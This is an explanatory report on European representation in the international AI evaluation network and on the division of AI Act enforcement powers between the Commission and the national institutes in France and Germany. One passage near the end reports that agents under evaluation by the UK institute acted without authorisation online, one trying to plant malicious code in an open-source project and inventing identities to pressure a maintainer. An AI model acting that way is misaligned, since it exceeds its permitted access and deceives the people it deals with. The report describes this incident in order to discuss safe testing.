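# Who represents Europe in international AI evaluation: the European Union and its member states

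## Europe's two seats in the international network of AI evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models and compare their testing methods. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Kenya, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Australia and the European Union. France is one of the European Union's 27 member states, so it takes part both in its own name and as part of the Union.

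The arrangement is odd because of how EU law divides the work. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises and enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, which are the models that the Network's members test. France cannot fine a developer for breaking those rules, but it runs a national institute that evaluates models, and it sits in the Network beside the Commission. Germany also opened an institute in August 2026 and may seek a seat. What such institutes are allowed to do, and who may claim to speak for Europe when several European representatives are present, depends on a few concepts that are easy to confuse.

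### Models, evaluations and the bodies involved

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind the chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and its developer or other companies can build it into many products. The EU regulates these models in Chapter V of the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Some of them carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A product that runs on a model is legally separate from the model. A bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, is an AI system, and a national regulator, known as a market surveillance authority, generally enforces the rules on it.

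Evaluation means testing what a model can do, what risks it carries and how well its safeguards work. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) describes evaluations as empirical tests of a system's behaviour and capabilities where the risks are serious, and gives cyber, chemical and biological misuse as examples. Testers first decide what they want to find out, such as whether a model can break into a company's computers without human help. They choose or build tasks that would reveal it, and fix the settings under which the model runs so that their scores can be compared with other teams'. Then they try to draw out the model's full ability, because a poorly prompted model looks weaker than it is. Finally, they score the results and search their logs for faults in the test. The UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation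 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) covers much the same steps in its summary of the Network's first guidance for outside evaluators.

In April 2026 the UK institute evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The finding interested other governments but had no direct legal effect, because the institute is a scientific body and not a regulator. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the role that such institutes could grow into with that of the American road-safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings that buyers and carmakers act on voluntarily.

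Supervision and enforcement, by contrast, involve checking that a provider obeys the law and compelling it to do so through binding requests, orders or fines. Much of the difficulty arises because the same experiment on a model can serve scientific or regulatory purposes, so a scientist's test and a regulator's test may look identical from the outside.

The European Commission acts through its AI Office, which carries out the Commission's tasks over general-purpose models and represents the EU in the Network. The member states advise the Commission through the AI Board, where each has a representative, but they remain responsible for their own national security. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that this responsibility is a reason for national evaluation capacity. They point out that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its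 effect on the Union market, not by the exposure of any single member state. A weakness that mattered chiefly to the German power grid might therefore concern the German government much more than the Commission. France's INESIA and Germany's DE-AISI are national institutes of this kind, which evaluate models but have no power to enforce the AI Act.

### From Seoul to San Diego and back

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety in November 2023, at a summit in the UK. TIME reported a year later that both wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the newest models themselves. Japan, Singapore and the EU, with its AI Office, followed in early 2024.

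At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, leaders representing ten countries and the European Union agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), from which the Network grew. The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the Network's launch at the same summit. It first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, the dates her department had announced in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Some accounts therefore date the Network from May 2024 and others from November.

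Political leaders spoke for states and for the Union in Seoul in May. In San Francisco in November, the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group then named itself, came instead from "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". It lists the European Commission among their places of origin, where later lists have the European Union. The word "offices" matters for Europe because the AI Office is a department of a regulator, and "institute" describes it poorly. TIME's report on the launch described the Network as including safety institutes from nine countries and left the EU off the list.

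France did not have an official institute at that point either. CSIS found only an AI evaluation programme, which two public research bodies, the metrology laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria, had announced in May 2024. CSIS guessed that an official institute might follow at the Paris summit in February 2025. The French government created INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten weeks after the San Francisco meeting, so a country could join the network without a finished national institute.

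The US institute was the first chair, according to NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and gave the group its present name, dropping the words "AI safety" and "institutes". The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK became Network Coordinator, a role its government describes as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement. The ten members stayed the same and met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference.

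### What the members have promised one another

The Seoul statement legally commits its signatories to very little. The leaders "affirm", "commend" and "acknowledge" various points, and on action they "express our shared intent to take steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding". These steps "may include" strengthening one another's capacity for research and testing, sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations and data sets, and setting up shared technical resources. The signatories qualified the sharing of information with "as appropriate" and the exchange of evaluations with "where appropriate". The statement sets no deadline, does not require members to hand over results, and provides no procedure against a member that does nothing.

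The UK government announced the statement on the day as an agreement that committed nations to work together. That fairly describes the politics, but a signatory could keep all its test results to itself without breaking any rule in the statement.

Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues wrote that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible to join or how members would make decisions. They thought it was more accurate to describe the Network as a gathering of entities than as an entity itself. It has since acquired a coordinator and produced joint guidance. The British announcements of December 2025 and July 2026 do not mention voting.

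Having two seats matters less for Europe because the network's members do not vote. France's own seat lets it hear the discussion at first hand, propose topics and publish under its own name. The stakes would be higher under the plan put forward by Adan and colleagues, which reserved full voting rights for a core tier of countries with a safety institute or an equivalent national body and made international organisations observers. Applied literally, it would have given France a vote but left the Union's status uncertain, since the Union is not a country and is more than an ordinary international organisation. Adan and colleagues also passed on a suggestion that would instead favour the Union. Many countries could take part through regional institutes, which would spare each of them the cost of building its own, and in Europe the AI Office is the obvious candidate for that role.

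Although the Network creates no obligations, its work can still matter legally. In 2024, CSIS noted that the AI Office was to develop codes of practice for developers of the most advanced models, and expected that the Office might draw on the Network's work if it was mature enough. It therefore advised the United States to value taking part in the Network alongside the Office. A testing method that ten evaluators agree is good science can thus shape what a European regulator expects of a company. Members that helped write the method will have had some influence over EU rules, and France can contribute both through its own seat and through the EU's.

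### Which Europeans have a seat

Three of the 27 member states, France, Germany and Italy, signed at Seoul alongside the Union, but only France went on to take a seat. According to CSIS, Germany and Italy were potential members after Seoul until September 2024, when Raimondo and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed that Kenya would be the last of the initial group. Adan and colleagues write that the two countries were participating only through the inclusion of the EU as a whole. The same was true of the 24 member states that had not signed, so 26 governments took part in the Network only through the AI Office's seat.

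The lack of an institute alone cannot explain the difference, because France had none when the Network first met. Germany now has an institute, DE-AISI. Germany's National Security Council decided on it on 8 June 2026, and the government formally announced its establishment in Berlin on 31 August.

Germany has probably not joined the Network since. The UK institute's post on the July 2026 meeting in Seoul still lists the original ten members, but it predates the opening in Berlin. Pralle and colleagues, in a text last updated in mid-October, still treat membership as an intention. They infer this from Germany's joint statements with the United Kingdom and France, but their reading goes somewhat further than the wording. The Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) agreed on 17 July that INESIA and its German counterpart would exchange knowledge and contribute to European efforts on AI safety.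 In the UK and German governments' 2026 *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, welcomed a growing international community of public institutions working on AI security. Neither passage mentions the Network or a request to join it. There is no sign that any other member state has joined, though a very recent accession cannot be ruled out.

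Wildberger added that the cooperation with Britain reflected Germany's membership of the EU and the powers that the AI Act gives to the AI Office. His saying this in a bilateral statement with a country outside the EU suggests that the German government saw a need to make the limits of the cooperation clear.

### Testing, speaking and passing information on

Dual representation here means that the EU and one or more of its member states each take part, in their own name, in the same international body. The Network is a clear case. INESIA has published advice to evaluators there under its own name, on the same footing as the institutes of Singapore and Canada. The Seoul Statement comes close because it includes three member states alongside the Union, but it is a joint declaration rather than a body. The partnership between Britain and Germany falls outside the definition because the Union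 is not a party to it. The British technology secretary Liz Kendall's plan, announced in April 2026, to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada also falls outside it. Bilateral ties of this sort raise a separate concern that the Union is not represented at all.

A member state that holds a seat in its own name does not thereby speak for Europe. Neither holding a seat nor speaking for Europe determines what a national institute may do in its laboratory. For example, an American developer might give INESIA early access to an unreleased model, and the French testers might find that it can help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers.

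The Commission has exclusive power over supervision and enforcement. If that power extends to evaluations without legal consequences, INESIA may have encroached on it by running the experiment. Otherwise, INESIA may have needed no one's permission.

French officials might present the finding to the Network as France's own or as the European view of the model. Whether they may do either depends more on the EU treaties than on the AI Act. In some fields the Union has exclusive external competence, the sole right to conclude international agreements. In all fields the member states owe the Union sincere cooperation, a duty to assist it and not to undermine its aims.

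The testers might want to share their results with the AI Office, which could act against the developer, or with fellow evaluators in London and Tokyo. But the developer may have given them access on the understanding that they would do neither.

By early August 2026, the core of Germany's DE-AISI was already at work and in contact with the AI Office and with its counterparts in France and Britain, according to a ministry spokesperson cited by Pralle and colleagues. Germany was thus building its capacity to test, and exchanging views with other evaluators, without its own seat in the Network. France was in the reverse position in November 2024, when it had a seat but did not yet have an official institute to fill it.

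Interests conflict most openly over sharing information. Adan and colleagues see good reasons for institutes to share results, because it avoids duplicate work and keeps those without access to a model informed. They also expect companies to be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if the results will be shared, and governments to withhold anything that bears on national security. In Europe the regulator is one of the possible recipients, so a developer has more to lose. The question is still open for Germany. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) says that what happens after the institute's researchers uncover a serious risk is one of the choices that matter far more than which city hosts the institute, the question German politicians had been competing over.

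## What only the Commission may do over general-purpose AI models

The European Commission and the member states share enforcement of the AI Act, which Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a hybrid model. For general-purpose AI models, however, the Commission has "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and must entrust the work to its AI Office, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*.

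Chapter V sets out the duties of providers, the companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), providers must keep technical documentation, give certain information to the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models and assess and mitigate the risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act.

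No national authority may enforce Chapter V, wherever the provider is based. France, for example, cannot fine Mistral for breaching its duties under the chapter, even though the company has its headquarters in Paris, and it cannot fine OpenAI either.

### Monitoring, alerts and requests for information

The AI Office starts by monitoring providers under Article 89, and much of its information comes from the providers themselves. Most relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with Chapter V. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, together with any available reports from outside evaluators, as the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the Commission about its provider, but they must identify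 themselves and give reasons.

Article 90 adds a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, selected by the Commission. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) describes how the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when its experts suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs at least a simple majority of the panel, according to its rules on EUR-Lex. The panel includes nationals of the member states, but they sit as experts and do not represent their governments. A national institute therefore cannot issue an alert itself. If France's INESIA found that a model could help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, it could try to interest the panel or write to the AI Office, but neither step would have the legal standing of a qualified alert.

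The Commission can request the documentation that a provider was already required to draw up, or any further information it needs to assess compliance. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* also allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request if it gives sufficient reasons.

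### Compelled access to a model

Documents show only what a provider has written about its model, so the AI Office will sometimes need to test the model itself. *Article 92* gives it two grounds for doing so.

The Commission's AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate models with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at Union level, even if it does not suspect the provider of a breach. The Act provides for such investigations "in particular" after a qualified alert, so the AI Office can also begin one without an alert.

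In both cases the AI Office must first consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board. Article 92 does not require it to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, as the Commission must elsewhere in the Act, for example when it assesses codes of practice. A government could argue against an evaluation in the Board, but could neither stop it nor force the AI Office to carry one out. The consultation does give member states some notice of an evaluation.

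The Commission can then demand access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out how deep that access may go. It can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour) and the infrastructure on which the model runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do, so that the provider cannot watch the evaluation and learn which weaknesses interest the regulator. The Commission must tailor the access to the purpose of the evaluation and specify it in a decision with a time limit.

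The AI Act gives a national institute no powers comparable to the Commission's over general-purpose AI models. It can test what the public can use, or what a developer agrees to show it.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf instead of using its own staff. It can appoint them directly from the scientific panel, through an open call, or under the EU's ordinary financial rules. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider concerned or with other providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, giving reasons, but cannot veto the appointment.

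These rules do not mention national evaluation institutes. An institute that wanted to serve as an independent expert would have to explain any testing agreement it had recently signed with a developer, since the agreement may well count as a contractual relationship. The voluntary access to models that gives an institute experience could therefore count against it.

### Measures and fines

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. *Article 93* of the Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101. A provider that refuses access to its model also risks a fine, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

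The Corporate Times' *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Article 94 guarantees providers procedural rights, and the Commission's implementing regulation adds detail. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then see the Commission's file, with limits to protect other companies' secrets. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

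The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if it makes an initial finding of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety. These measures may include keeping a model off the market. A provider might challenge such an order by arguing that the Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that concern the arrangements for evaluations and fines, and that a power to block a model needs a firmer legal basis. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to ask for the same restriction.

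### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

Companies often build products on models they did not develop. A national market surveillance authority polices only the product, so it may find that it needs information about the underlying model.

Suppose a German software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and runs on an American developer's model. In 2028 the Federal Network Agency, Germany's central regulator for enforcing the AI Act, receives complaints that the tool marks down older applicants. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover recruitment tools, will have applied since December 2027, so the agency can demand the software company's records, test the tool and order changes without asking the Commission.

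The software company replies that it only passes each application to the model and does not know why the model prefers younger people. The American developer declines to explain. Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 75*, the agency can now ask the AI Office for help if it has made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself and cannot finish its investigation without it. The AI Office enforces access to the information and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. The agency must keep the information confidential, and it still decides whether the recruitment tool breaks the law.

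The agency may suspect that the developer has also broken the law, for example by giving inadequate documentation to companies that build on its model. The duty to provide that documentation falls under Chapter V, so the agency cannot itself act on the suspicion. Under Article 88(2), it can ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate for the agency's own work. The article sets no deadline for an answer and does not oblige the Commission to agree. The software company, as a customer of the developer, could also file its own complaint.

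A request for enforcement under Chapter V could begin with information from a national evaluation institute. Germany is building its institute, DE-AISI, from two authorities, one of which is the Federal Network Agency. Pralle and colleagues warn that providers may fear that the agency could use what they voluntarily show DE-AISI to request enforcement. They suggest that the institute share with the agency only general findings that do not concern a particular developer.

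But if the American developer also sells the recruitment tool, one company is responsible for both the model and the product, and the AI Office alone supervises both. The German agency can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into the tool. The AI Office must reply within four months and say whether it intends to act and, if not, why.

### What the digital omnibus changed

That last result comes from the "digital omnibus", a set of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments did not change Articles 88 to 94 or 101, so the Commission's powers over models are the same as before, but they did change how powers over products are divided between the Commission and national authorities.

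The original Act already favoured Union-level supervision where one provider supplied both the model and the system. The legislators explained in a recital, reproduced by Springlex, that they wanted to avoid overlapping competences. The omnibus made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for such systems and extended its remit to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group, so a developer can no longer bring its chatbot under a national regulator by selling it through a subsidiary. The AI Office also gained responsibility for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as an assistant built into a major social network, regardless of who developed the underlying model.

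The member states kept the power to supervise AI systems in several sensitive areas, even where one company supplies both the model and the system. The European Parliament and Council left national authorities to supervise AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, and AI used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They did the same for certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. If a developer supplied both the model and the system that helps run the German power grid, the AI Office would supervise the model and a German authority would supervise the system.

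| Case | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the product |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's chatbot on another company's model | Commission | National authority |
| A developer's own chatbot | Commission | AI Office |
| An assistant built into a very large online platform | Commission | AI Office |
| A developer's own system for running a power grid | Commission | National authority |

The AI Office also has powers over the products under its control that it lacks over models. It can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from national authorities if the company resists. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, contain no power of entry. The AI Office may borrow investigators from national competent authorities, with their agreement, for these inspections and other supervisory work on products. INESIA, which has no enforcement role, falls outside this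 arrangement.

On balance the omnibus moved power towards Brussels. Member states were also slow to set up their share of enforcement. In July 2025, a week before the deadline for naming their authorities, 21 of them had not yet submitted a national law to implement the Act and 13 had not announced their authorities, by Pinto's count. France was among the countries for which she found no public information. It had created INESIA six months earlier to evaluate models, a task the Act does not require of it, but had not yet publicly named the regulators it was obliged to name.

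### The powers since August 2026

On its help site for the Act, the European Commission wrote of 2 August 2026 that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The AI Office had been holding technical compliance dialogues with providers for a year, to clarify what the rules require and improve how providers handle systemic risks. It would continue these dialogues and, if anything, intensify them. The Office regards them as the "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers, including fines, for cases where dialogue is not enough.

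Around the same date, the Commission put the necessary procedures in place, publishing its rules on access to models on 21 July and a form for complaints from downstream companies on 31 July. The number of formal decisions is a poor measure of how active the AI Office is, because the Commission has no reason to adopt one when a provider changes its practices during a dialogue. But providers in these dialogues now know that if they decline to answer a question, the Commission can turn it into a request backed by the threat of a fine.

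The AI Office's ability to carry out demanding evaluations depends partly on its staff. It had more than 140 employees by mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these numbers to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The omnibus has since given the office more products to supervise. It also requires the EU to allocate "adequate resources" to the office, but sets no number and leaves the matter to the budget procedure.

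The Commission sees a shortage of evaluators in Europe, noting in its July 2026 action plan that most of the leading external bodies that test models before release are based outside the EU. It plans to support a new EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which would cover at least cybersecurity and build on expertise in the member states. Only the Commission can compel access to a model, but this power is less useful if the Commission lacks people who can evaluate the model, so it has a practical reason to want capable institutes in Paris and Berlin.

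### Enforcement power and competence

The Commission's exclusive powers over general-purpose AI models do not by themselves give the Union sole authority over the subject or bar France from representing itself in a network about it, because "exclusive" refers to two different legal ideas.

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, so only the Commission may apply that chapter to a company. Exclusive competence over a subject is much broader. Where the EU treaties grant it, as they do for customs and for monetary policy in the euro area, member states may legislate only with the Union's permission or to carry out its acts. The treaties do not list artificial intelligence among these subjects. The European Parliament and the Council based the omnibus on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Union to harmonise national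 laws for the sake of the internal market. The internal market is a shared competence, so member states may still legislate where the Union has not.

The European Parliament and Council added to the confusion by writing, in a recital to the omnibus, that the Commission has "exclusive competence as regards general-purpose AI models under Article 88". "Competence" here most plausibly has the sense lawyers use when they call a court competent to hear a case, though out of context the phrase suggests authority over the whole subject. Article 88 covers only powers to supervise and enforce one chapter, and a recital explains a law but cannot enlarge it. The article also refers to the division of competences under the treaties, which an ordinary EU law could not change in any case.

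The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, similarly lets only the Commission enforce the additional duties of the largest platforms. A French ministry that commissions a study of how such a platform affects teenagers is not enforcing those duties. Likewise, Article 88 alone does not stop France from studying models or discussing them with other governments.

Shared competence does not let France legislate freely either. The Union has already legislated on what providers must do, so a French law requiring every provider to submit its models to INESIA before releasing them in France would probably conflict with the AI Act, unless France could justify it on grounds of national security. The Union's rules may also limit the agreements that member states can conclude abroad, but Article 88 does not settle this, which depends on the treaties and the case law of the EU's Court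 of Justice.

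## The national evaluation institutes of France and Germany

France and Germany each built an evaluation institute by pooling staff and expertise from existing public bodies, which kept their other duties. The French institute, INESIA, draws mainly on technical and research bodies, while the German one, DE-AISI, draws on two regulators.

| | INESIA (France) | DE-AISI (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Inaugurated on 31 January 2025 | Decision on 8 June 2026, opening on 31 August 2026 |
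| Responsible | Defence and national security secretariat (SGDSN), enterprise directorate (DGE) | Digital ministry, interior ministry |
| Member bodies | ANSSI, Inria, LNE, PEReN | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Federal Network Agency |
| Legal form | No separate legal entity | "Virtual" for now, permanent form undecided |
| Role in regulation | Supports it | None, according to the government |

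### INESIA

Clara Chappaz, then the member of the French government responsible for AI, inaugurated INESIA. The SGDSN and the DGE lead the institute, according to LNE (2025), the national metrology laboratory, which is a member of INESIA. The SGDSN works for the prime minister and coordinates security policy across the ministries, while the DGE is part of the economy ministry and promotes French business. LNE describes the institute's purpose as protecting national security and building the public trust needed for people to adopt AI widely.

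The four member bodies have different skills. ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency, and Inria does computer science research. PEReN is a government unit of data specialists who help regulators examine digital platforms. LNE specialises in measurement and reports more than 1,500 AI evaluations over more than 15 years, in fields such as language processing, image processing and robotics. Much of that work must predate today's general-purpose models, and checking how often a program misreads an image is quite different from finding out whether a model can break into a company's network.

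Wählisch points out that France did not create a separate legal entity for INESIA. This allowed the government to start quickly, without a new law or a recruitment round. It also means that a developer that wants to give INESIA confidential access to a model presumably has to sign an agreement with one of its four members or with the French state, and needs to know which members will see the results.

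LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and "regulation support". It does not explain the third or say which regulators INESIA would support. For AI products, the meaning is fairly easy to guess. If a French regulator suspected that a recruitment tool marked down older applicants, LNE could test whether it did, and the regulator would decide whether the tool broke the law. For general-purpose models, the only regulator is the Commission, so INESIA could support enforcement only by helping the Commission's AI Office, which LNE's account of the institute does not mention.

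LNE, a member of INESIA, also offers its own facilities and services to organisations that have to deal with the AI Act. Its customers may therefore include companies whose models INESIA evaluates. The Commission would have to consider such contracts if it wanted to appoint LNE as an independent expert.

INESIA receives support from France 2030, the state's investment programme, but LNE gives no amount. In September 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). France 2030 also funds this programme, which Inria runs as the national agency for digital research programmes. LaLIST does not mention INESIA, so it would be wrong to treat the sum as the institute's budget. Even if all of it went to INESIA, it would be less than a fifth of what the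 UK AI Security Institute receives in a single year.

France already had a seat in the international network of institutes before it created INESIA, which became its permanent representative there. LNE wrote in February 2025, however, that France was joining the network by creating INESIA.

### DE-AISI

Germany endorsed the Seoul statement in May 2024 but took more than two years to act on its support for national institutes. The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, then decided to create DE-AISI. Pralle and colleagues think its main concern was what advanced models mean for German cybersecurity. The press reported broader aims. According to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, these included security against cyberattacks and safety, in the sense of keeping models from endangering humanity. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für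 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) added that the institute would examine laws for use in a crisis, which later accounts of the opening don't mention.

The institute started work in Berlin on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). In its first phase it has only a "virtual" core, which draws on capacity at the BSI for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety. The digital and interior ministries are therefore both responsible for the institute, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026).

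DE-AISI will evaluate capable models, analyse their effects on security and advise the government on strategy. The digital ministry's announcement of the opening cited recent AI safety incidents and the growing risk that people could lose control of very capable models. Pralle and colleagues note that, according to the announcement, the institute will also study the opportunities that advanced models bring Germany, as well as the risks, and share security-relevant findings with businesses and civil society.

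The German government has been more explicit than LNE about how its institute should relate to the EU. It wants DE-AISI to complement the AI Act's arrangements without duplicating them, but has not said which evaluations DE-AISI would leave to the AI Office. Wählisch warns that without a clear division of labour, Germany risks competing assessments of the same model and confusion about who must respond to a serious threat.

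Germans also disagree about what the institute should study. The digital industry association Bitkom, in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, wants it to concentrate on threats to national security and sovereignty, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom would exclude labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics, which it considers the responsibility of other bodies. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) would include privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing, according to Wählisch. The broader remit would bring the institute closer to the work of regulators, so developers might be less sure that it was a purely scientific partner.

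The choice of models is also open. Pralle and colleagues argue that DE-AISI should look beyond general-purpose models with systemic risk and cover specialised ones that could cause comparable harm, such as models trained on genomes, which might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model could fall outside Chapter V if it is not general-purpose, and a German evaluation of it would then hardly overlap with the AI Office's work. But they caution that defining the frontier too widely could overextend the institute.

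#### Money, staff and legal form

The August announcement gave neither a budget nor a number of posts. Bitkom had asked for at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year afterwards, roughly the level of the UK institute, which by its count employs more than 250 people. It wanted the government to release the money in stages, as the German institute hired leading experts. It also wanted one ministry, preferably the digital ministry, to be clearly in charge, but the government has assigned the institute to two.

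Bitkom favours turning the institute into a limited company owned by the federal government, as do Pralle and colleagues, mainly because of pay. German budget law generally prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, and developers compete for the same specialists. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is a state-owned company with its own statute, which lets it depart from the pay rule for compelling reasons. The statute also lets it manage 30% of its annual federal allocation more freely, including by carrying money over into later years. DE-AISI would need similar legislation, because becoming a company would not alone provide these freedoms.

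The state would still own a company of this kind, and the government would appoint its director and could issue instructions. The change might help the institute hire people, but it would protect the institute's findings from political pressure only if the statute or articles of association required it.

In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure. A Bundestag notice of 27 October, *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), reports that the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding and intended to build it up step by step. The site for the second phase also seems to be undecided. Saarland, which had offered to cover the institute's rent for a time, has said it will try again.

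Germany must also decide how to keep DE-AISI's own tests safe. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet, as Wählisch recounts. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it. They found and disclosed the incident themselves. Wählisch concludes that the German institute will need continuous monitoring, strict limits on outside access and an independent process for reviewing serious incidents.

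### A non-regulatory institute built from two regulators

The German government describes DE-AISI as explicitly not a regulatory authority, according to Fame Systems, and as a "think and do tank", according to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). Pralle and colleagues report that the BSI has also said the institute will not regulate or carry out market surveillance. But both agencies at its core do regulate.

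The Federal Network Agency, or Bundesnetzagentur (2026), announced on 29 July that it had become Germany's market surveillance authority for the AI Act, the single point of contact and the office that receives complaints. The core of DE-AISI was already at work by early August, so the agency took up its regulatory and non-regulatory roles at almost the same time.

The BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security. In a March 2026 statement on the bill that gave the Federal Network Agency its new task, it supported close ties between that agency's market surveillance and the BSI's technical expertise (BSI, 2026). The two agencies were therefore preparing to cooperate on regulation before the government asked them to carry out scientific evaluations of models together.

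The government's statements make clear that DE-AISI cannot order a company to do anything, but not how far its staff and files will be separate from those of the two agencies. As long as the institute is virtual, its testers presumably remain employees of the BSI or the Federal Network Agency. Suppose a developer shows DE-AISI an unreleased model, and a tester from the BSI discovers that it can exploit a flaw in software that German hospitals use. The developer may have asked the tester to keep the result confidential, but the tester's employer is responsible for protecting German networks against this kind of attack. Declaring the institute non-regulatory does not resolve which obligation comes first.

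Pralle and colleagues warn that such an arrangement could make developers more reluctant to grant confidential access, though they cite no developer that has refused for this reason. The warning is plausible because developers can decline to give it. Separating evaluation from regulation would not guarantee access either. The UK institute has no regulatory powers, and Pralle and colleagues point to recent reports that even it has had trouble seeing models before their release.

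Wählisch worries instead that nobody will act on what the institute finds. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand corrective action, when the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office must be involved, and when to tell the public. Without a formal procedure, he argues, DE-AISI could produce technically impressive research that changes nothing. On this view, some closeness to regulators is useful.

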